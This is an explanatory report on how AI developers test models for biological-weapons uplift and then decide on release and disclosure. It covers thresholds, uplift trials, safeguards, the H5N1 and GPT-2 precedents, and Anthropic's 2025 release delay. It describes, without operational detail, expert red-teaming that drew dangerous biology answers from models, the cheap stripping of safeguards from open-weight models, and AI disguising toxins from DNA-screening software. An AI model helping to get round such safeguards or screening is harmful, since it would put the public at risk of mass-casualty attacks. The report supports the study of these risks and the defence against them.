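# How AI developers decide on release and disclosure when tests show a model could help with biological weapons

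## The finding, the decision and who is told

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a new one, the leading developers test whether it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Sometimes the tests indicate that it could, or the developer cannot rule this out. In either case, the company has to decide what to do with the model and whom to tell about the result.

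Many developers have written down in advance how they mean to decide, in a policy usually called a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and governments have since added legal duties to report.

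### Why developers test a chatbot for weapons help

General chatbots learn biology without being trained as virologists, because their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of the subject. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year the company's Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology problems in the lab. The experts were answering questions in their own specialities. Unlike a search engine, which also gives access to much of this knowledge, a capable model might sort good sources from bad and help when a procedure goes wrong.

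There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development."

Companies' public commitments cover the whole CBRN range and explosives, according to TIME, but biology gets most of the attention, partly because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands, but the gas could not pass from city to city as an infection can. Nuclear weapons could do more harm, but they need fissile material, which governments control. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts this with biological threats,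 which start from substances that are abundant in nature. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. More of the remaining barrier is therefore know-how, which a chatbot can supply.

The size of the danger remains in dispute. The Irish Times' September 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence*, cites the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who sees no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk. Anthropic considers the danger a low-probability, high-impact scenario and admits that its staff disagree about how large it is.

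### Uplift and thresholds

Developers want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares six companies' policies and finds that they use slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Several policies add a higher threshold for help to experts or state programmes, typically with novel weapons.

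A threshold based on risk would be closer to what everyone cares about, but it would require companies to estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack, which nobody can do reliably. A model's ability is easier to measure, but none of the six companies had a settled meaning for "significant". They also measured uplift against different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time.

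The choice of baseline can determine the result. A moving baseline measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other models and sources already make possible. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each may find almost no uplift while the absolute level of help keeps rising. A baseline fixed at a particular year avoids this problem, but over time it becomes less representative of the conditions in which the model will be used.

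### Four kinds of finding

**A high score on a knowledge test.** Knowledge tests are cheap and repeatable, and developers can run them on every version of a model. But the scores can understate what a model knows, because it may refuse questions it could answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models with identical weights, the parameters that determine what a model can do. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved life-science organisations, refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. When OpenAI counted GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals as correct answers to estimate its underlying ability, the score rose to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

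A model's benchmark score cannot establish whether a novice would get the same help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that benchmarks do not capture whether novices can get expert-level answers from a model or apply them over a long task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the models working alone often beat the people they were assisting. So a model's own score may overstate the help a beginner gets from it today, and more practised users may get more help than a trial with beginners shows.

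**An expert may draw a worrying answer out of a model.** In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to obtain dangerous help from a model to measure the risk. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the US think tank RAND, recalled watching models answer questions about biological attacks during federal red-teaming. The answers struck her as creative and useful, and the models gave them fluently and very confidently. Experts notice things that a multiple-choice test misses. But the answers depend partly on the expert, who knows what to ask and which answer to pursue. Red-teaming also usually lacks a comparison group, and a fluent answer may contain errors that only laboratory work would expose.

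**Better plans by people using the model.** One group drafts a plan using only the internet, another also uses the model, and specialists grade both plans. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days, and the groups given a Claude model without its safeguards scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. This is direct evidence of uplift in planning, but participants don't have to acquire anything or make a procedure work. On the other hand, a real attacker would have more than two days.

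**Better laboratory work by people using the model** is the finding that comes closest to the real question, but it is slow and expensive to obtain. A positive result on safe practice tasks would not show whether the same people could acquire dangerous material, turn it into a weapon and release it. A negative result is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2024 pilot found no uplift, but it had eight participants, and those with only the internet did surprisingly well. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes a SecureBio and RAND analysis of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial, in which models frequently gave incorrect advice. If bad advice partly explains why novices gained so little, the result may not hold for a later model that gives better advice.

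No ethical experiment can close the remaining gap, because nobody can test someone actually building a bioweapon, as Guerra told the Irish Times. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, though the Forum concedes that researchers do not yet know which combination is enough.

### What a developer can do with the model

Companies can respond to the same finding in different ways. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the restrictions a company can place on a model after release, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. Most of these measures can also be used before release. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

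| Option | What it costs | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | Nothing to the company at first; the public carries the risk | It can withdraw a model it hosts, but not the help that users have already had |
| Release with safeguards | Upkeep and monitoring; some legitimate biology questions go unanswered | Yes, it can tighten or loosen them while it hosts the model |
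| Delay | Revenue, and ground lost to competitors | Yes, at any time |
| Retrain or filter the training data | Computing time, and possibly useful biological knowledge | Yes, if it keeps the earlier version |
| Restrict to vetted users | Staff for checks; qualified people without an institution may lose out | Widening access is easy; narrowing it disrupts users who depend on the model |
| Keep internal | Most of the income; theft and misuse by insiders remain possible | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
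| Stop development | The investment so far; a rival may build the same ability anyway | Yes, unless it deletes the model |

Safeguards are measures that keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. Developers can train the model to refuse, check accounts, monitor use, and run classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests or answers. The main drawback of safeguards is that they can hinder scientific research. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop some researchers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual way to train a model to refuse, using human feedback, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

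Developers combine these options. Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate mission, a credible use and control over who has access.

Almost every "yes" in the table's last column depends on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. If it releases open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer can no longer enforce restrictions on its use. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from such models was cheap and close to trivial. Even a hosted model gets harder to withdraw over time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that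 companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once customers have built it into their services, and that the first company to do so will lose out to less careful rivals. This is a reason to limit access at first, since a company can easily widen it later.

### Whom a developer can tell

Management needs the result early, while the release is still easy to delay. A board can ask whether a launch date has influenced how the evidence was interpreted, and it can overrule management. Staff can challenge the interpretation, and they can report a serious finding outside the company if the company withholds it. Each extra person told inside the company also makes a leak more likely.

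Governments can do the most in response to a finding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal, lists some of their options: testing similar models for the same ability, asking DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening of orders, requiring better protection of model weights, and warning allies. Government agencies may also have information about hostile groups' plans that no developer can get. But both the dangerous content and the company's trade secrets could leak from them.

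Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, therefore proposed giving different recipients different information. Only government would learn how a developer built a model and which biology data it used. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive the results of dangerous-capability tests and a description of the safeguards. Other developers could then check their own models for the same ability, though they would receive reports only if they contributed them. Experts could judge whether the test supports the conclusion. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company that must disclose what it finds may decide to look less hard.

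The public usually learns of a finding through the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Outsiders can use it to hold the company to its own policy, and legislators can use it as evidence, but attackers may also learn from it which model to try. According to *Coordinated Disclosure*, defenders have time to prepare as long as hostile actors either do not know of a dangerous ability or cannot access a system that has it. Publicity is therefore far less dangerous when access to the model is tightly restricted than when anyone can download it. The amount of detail also matters, since announcing that a model has crossed a threshold reveals much less than publishing the test answers that showed it had.

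### One invented finding

Suppose a company runs a planning trial on a new model with the safeguards off. Volunteers with only the internet average 30 points out of 100, and those with the model average 60. The company concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, meaning it cannot show with enough confidence that the model is below it. This conclusion is about the model's ability, so adding a filter does not change it.

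The company now adds refusal training and classifiers and repeats the trial. The assisted group averages 33. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. The three-point gap captures only part of it, because someone may steal the weights or find a way past the filters that the volunteers missed. The residual risk also depends on how the company releases the model, even though the model's ability stays the same. If the company published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the 60 would be the relevant number again. If it offered a less restricted version to vetted laboratories, each user would get more help, but far fewer people could ask for it.

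Whether to release the model and what to disclose about it are separate decisions. The company could launch the model with safeguards and tell nobody about the trial, or it could brief a government institute a month before launch and publish only the conclusion in the system card. If it keeps the model internal, it may not publish a system card at all, even though a rival might be a few months from the same ability and a government could use the time to prepare.

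If a freely downloadable model already lifts volunteers to 55, the company can fairly argue that its own release adds little. That weakens the case for holding back but strengthens the case for telling the government, because the trial has shown that a dangerous model is already publicly available.

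## Up to 2024: withheld research and promises to hold back models

Biologists had to decide what to publish about dangerous results long before AI developers did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that true and useful information can help someone do harm once it spreads. AI companies later borrowed ideas from biology and software security, and in 2023 they began promising to hold back any model that proved too dangerous.

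### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011, two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health wrote papers on H5N1 bird flu for the journals Science and Nature. The virus rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had produced versions that spread between ferrets, which suggested that H5N1 might one day spread between people.

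The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, how much of the two H5N1 studies the journals should print. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a request, which the journals were free to refuse. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the move unprecedented and reported that both journals responded cautiously but might comply.

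The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board members' explanation, which David Relman also signed. They thought the warning was worth spreading because countries could prepare for a virus that might arise naturally, but they worried that the experimental details would help someone make one deliberately. Some scientists and health officials would still need those details, so the government said it was working on a secure way to share them.

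The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, questioning the authors and receiving a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, and they had heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Flu surveillance depends on countries sharing what they find, and the majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information they needed. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be put to harmful use immediately, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from it soon. The government sided with the majority in April.

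Mostly the same experts had reached opposite conclusions about mostly the same research in a little over three months, partly because the promised system for sharing details securely did not yet exist. Without it, the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody. Both the majority and the dissenters called the need for such a system critical. The board also thought scientists should look for dangerous uses early in a project, because the dangerous result already exists by the time a manuscript is ready.

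### Drug-design software that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs, was invited to speak at a Swiss government conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. Its software normally avoids toxic molecules. To prepare the talk, its researchers had the software look for them instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and some were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the exercise in a 2022 journal article.

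Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, argues that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not whether the new molecules would be toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons.

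The researchers left details of their approach out of the article but showed them to the reviewers. They also had the article approved by the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that organised the conference. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, and that publication took five months. These cuts may have slowed a reader who wanted to copy the work, but the company's software resembled readily available open-source programs. Many newspapers also described the basic idea, which was simple enough to explain in a single article.

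Publicity did help the researchers reach people who could act. Ekins lists contacts with the White House, the FBI and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, among others. The researchers also used the article to recommend that developers offer such models through a controlled online interface and that scientists have a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities. Ekins still asks whether they should have published it.

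### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI had already faced a similar decision about a language model. In February 2019, its *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject but sometimes wrote nonsense, such as fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, or to impersonate others; nobody was worried about weapons. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

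In May, OpenAI said it would continue the experiment by releasing larger and larger versions, leaving time after each one to study how people used it. Meanwhile, it gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research. Before releasing the next size up, it considered how soon others would build something similar, whether there was evidence of misuse, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

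OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after the announcement. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release. Another OpenAI partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

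By then, withholding the model had less effect. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it in August, six months after the announcement. OpenAI had expected something like this, and had said from the start that its strategy would initially limit who could copy the model and give others time to discuss the implications.

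It's hard to tell whether the delay did any good, because the lack of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Opinion was split from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. "Zero-day" is a term from computer security, a field with its own customs for disclosing dangerous information.

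### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a software flaw

A zero-day is a flaw in a program that the maker does not yet know about. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a fix. The maker sends the fix to users, and the finder then publishes the details. Publication lets other companies check their own products for the same mistake and gives users who have put off updating a reason to hurry. The deadline also puts pressure on makers who would rather ignore the problem.

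This works because once users have installed the fix, an attacker who reads about the flaw can do little with it. When a language model can help with a weapon, the developer can try to remove the ability, block it with safeguards or keep the model from users. Removal is the closest to a software fix, but the developer has to show that the ability is really gone. Safeguards leave the ability in the model, where someone who steals the model could use it. Keeping the model from users doesn't stop others from training a similar one, as the copies of GPT-2 showed. So a developer may never be able to safely publish everything it found.

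There is also usually no outsider to set a deadline for disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software can threaten to publish it, but an AI company mostly tests its own unreleased models. If it withholds a worrying result, people outside the company may not know there is anything to disclose.

The analogy works much better for weaknesses in the safeguards. If someone finds a way past a classifier, they can report it privately, and the developer can fix the weakness for every user of a model it hosts.

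It also works when the weakness lies in other software, as a later project on DNA orders showed. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleagues began investigating whether AI could disguise known toxins from this software, and they found that it could. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team then worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute fixes. The researchers published their paper in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

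Deciding whom to tell in the meantime was difficult. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who worked on the fixes, recalls asking how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told, since secrecy would hardly slow them down. That test is useful because it depends on what a person could already do rather than on how well known they are.

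Even with the fixes in place, the researchers and the journal restricted access to some of the information, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The researchers had consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted full transparency while others urged restraint. As a compromise, they divided the data and code into tiers by how hazardous each part was. Scientists who want the restricted material apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving anything.

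Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system. The system is close to what the H5N1 board had asked for thirteen years earlier. The researchers also allowed for declassifying material once the risk subsides, set out a way to transfer the archive to another trusted organisation, and gave the non-profit an endowment to keep the scheme running.

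### The first biological red-teaming of large models

By the time Horvitz's project began, AI companies had started to test whether their general-purpose chatbots could help with dangerous biology. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it recruited more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, to test the model for many kinds of harm.

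The testers who looked at weapons concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough to let someone make one, but that it could save a would-be attacker time by finding hard-to-locate public information and explaining it to a non-expert. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it this way. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, then released it and published the testers' conclusions in a system card the same day.

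In July 2023, Anthropic published an account of a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its models. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers as good as an expert's. Such answers were infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the models' help to an attacker was probably still small but was growing quickly, and might become a serious danger within two or three years. It also found that changing how the models were trained and filtering their answers reduced the harmful output.

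Anthropic told some people more than it told the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that month that the company had briefed government officials and was piloting a way to warn other AI companies about such risks. Its public account gave the conclusions but left out the questions and answers behind them. The biosecurity board first proposed a similar compromise for the bird flu papers, which was to publish the warning but share the details only with selected people.

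Both exercises relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic did not begin running trials with one until 2024.

### From testing to promises

Seven companies made the first joint promises at the White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, including for biological risks. They also agreed to share information about dangers with governments and each other. But they did not agree on what should happen after a bad result, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and still release the model without breaking its promise. An executive order in October went further than these promises on reporting, but not on release.

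In September, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to acting on test results. The policy drew on ideas from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and required stronger protection for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The promise remained in the policy until 2026.

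Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its latest model, at level 2. The model sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk. A model would reach level 3, or ASL-3, if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

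Anthropic deliberately left rival language models out of this comparison, which kept the baseline from shifting as those models improved. It also judged the level by what a model could do with its refusal training removed, since someone who stole the model could probably remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to pass a different test, in which world-class experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards switched on. The company expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject, and noted that a model with published weights might never pass. Anthropic would have to put protection against theft in place even earlier, before training an ASL-3 model.

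To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic planned to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of being dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the warning in one round, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it should still be below the dangerous level when tested again. This reasoning depends on knowing where that level is, and Anthropic conceded that it was not possible to put a true upper limit on what a generative model could do.

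OpenAI set out its rule in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated several kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as low, medium, high or critical. A model would be rated high if it gave meaningful help towards making such a weapon to people with only basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower. Company leaders would make the decision, and the board could overrule them.

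Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its biological thresholds covered models that could significantly help non-experts with known threats or experts with novel ones. If a model set off a warning before protections were ready, DeepMind would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The company expected to have the framework fully in place in early 2025.

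That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included firms from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France as well as the large American developers. Each agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

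### What the if-then rule left open

The frameworks all required a developer to put specified safeguards in place before releasing a model that tests showed had reached a threshold. A company could still release a model that could help someone build a weapon if the safeguards were good enough. The company would judge this itself, although it also had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

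The thresholds for biological weapons were vague. Anthropic's first policy set the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, but the company was still developing its tests for biological weapons with outside experts. It acknowledged that such tests were fundamentally difficult and that disagreements remained about how an attack might happen.

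Anthropic could also change the rule while applying it. If a test triggered a warning, the company would pause training and investigate. If it then decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This is reasonable if the first test really was poor, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or making an excuse to continue. Changes did need approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

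Anthropic made its firmest disclosure commitments to its own governing bodies. It would give test results promptly to the board and the Trust, and would publish them after release "where possible", or later if delay served safety. It planned to share red-teaming results with other AI developers, subject to security and legal limits, and to involve the authorities in the worst cases of misuse. But its procedural commitments did not include telling a government that a model had reached ASL-3.

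The 2023 policy was also unclear about what to do when tests gave no firm answer. Anthropic (2024) addressed this in a revised policy that October, which also made the CBRN threshold more concrete. A model would cross it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. The company would have to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below the threshold, using tests with the model's safety measures switched off. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the ASL-3 protections.

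This made doubt about a model's danger a reason for stronger safeguards. It also let Anthropic release a model without settling how dangerous it was, as long as those safeguards were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the evidence was good enough. If they decided to release a model based on that evidence, they would first have to explain their reasoning to the board and the Trust.

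## February 2025: a ten-day delay and the trials behind it

When Anthropic adopted its rule on doubtful results in October 2024, little published evidence suggested that a company would need it soon. Two studies from January 2024 had compared people working on attack plans with and without a language model, and neither had found a clear difference. In February 2025, a trial of the same general kind delayed one of Anthropic's releases.

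### The evidence in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

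Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so either could plausibly be due to chance. The model also didn't save any time. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

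*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on a RAND red-team exercise in which small groups played attackers and drafted plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. According to AI CERTs, a training company, teams of three spent up to 80 hours on a plan. Experts then scored each plan on whether it would work biologically and operationally.

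*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary posted on a discussion forum, describes 12 teams, plus three more with different backgrounds. The experts judged none of the plans viable, and their scores showed no statistically detectable difference between plans made with a model and plans made without one.

Both studies reassured people, but some summaries claimed more than the results supported. RAND wrote in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) quoted a stronger claim from RAND's publicity, that language models do not increase the risk. He thought both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results, in RAND's case because the exercise had tested only planning.

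A small study can miss a real effect. OpenAI had about 25 people in each of its four groups, and it warned that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It had chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a mark of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the difference was not significant. These results are consistent with GPT-4 giving either no help or a moderate amount. RAND's more reassuring finding was that even the teams with a model had failed to produce a workable plan, but this applied only to the models of the time.

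### An alarm days before release

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior members of its safety team messaged Dario Amodei. They feared that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and its competitors were hurrying to release models.

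Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in California. The team gathered in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, who were also attending, and ran more tests while Amodei joined by video. The team offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the launch on schedule. Amodei replied that they would not do a good job at that pace and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late, and Amodei later called the delay "painful".

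TIME reported in March 2026 that the delay lasted ten days and was caused by a controlled trial whose results suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which retells TIME's story, adds that after hours of studying the results, the team still did not know whether the model was safe.

The two accounts differ on small points, such as which town the conference was in, but almost a week of testing fits within a ten-day delay. Both rely heavily on Anthropic's own people, and the story supports the company's marketing of itself as careful. It still shows that a test result could delay a launch even when delay was expensive. Anthropic spent the extra days finding out whether the model needed stronger safeguards, concluded that it did not, and released it under ASL-2, the ordinary protections it already used.

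### What Anthropic disclosed at the time

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives the trial's scores, acknowledges "some uplift" and warns of a substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. But its account of the release decision does not mention a delay. It comes closest when it says that the initial results "revealed complex patterns in model capabilities" and led to several extra rounds of argument between the red team and an internal group whose job was to criticise the team's findings.

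In March, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the model had given novices some uplift, but that even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic again left out the delay, and argued that this kind of testing "helps us move faster, not slower." The public learned of the delay on 19 May, about three months after it happened, from Bloomberg's profile of Amodei, which Bloomberg Law also ran as *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

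Anthropic considered some cut-offs and results too sensitive to publish, but it shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received a report containing the highest scores that any version of the model had achieved. The US and British government institutes for AI safety and security also tested the model before release, and Anthropic used their analysis in deciding which protections it needed.

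The system card told the public what Anthropic had found and decided, but it left out the delay. Readers therefore could not tell how close the decision had been, or that the safety team had raised the alarm only days before the planned launch. Disclosing these facts would not have given an attacker anything useful.

### How the trial worked

Each participant had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Participants could use any software they liked, but nobody coached them in using it.

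The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. Anthropic ran the trial once with its own employees and once with people recruited through a contractor, Sepal AI. It repeated the trial a few months later for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of 8 to 10 people from Sepal AI and another contractor, Mercor.

| Model and participants | Average score, internet only | Average score with the model | Ratio |
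|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic compared the ratios with two cut-offs. Its analysis of possible attacks suggested that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that the risk would be acceptable at 2.8 times or less. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided before the trial that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 ability.

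Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below all of these marks. One Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, but no participant produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. This result is less reassuring if a real attacker would notice and correct the mistakes, and a two-day exercise on paper cannot show whether one would.

Opus 4 also scored below the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3 ability and released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. The company was evidently leaving a margin below the cut-off, though it had not said in advance how wide the margin should be. It had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 2.1 to be far enough below the cut-off.

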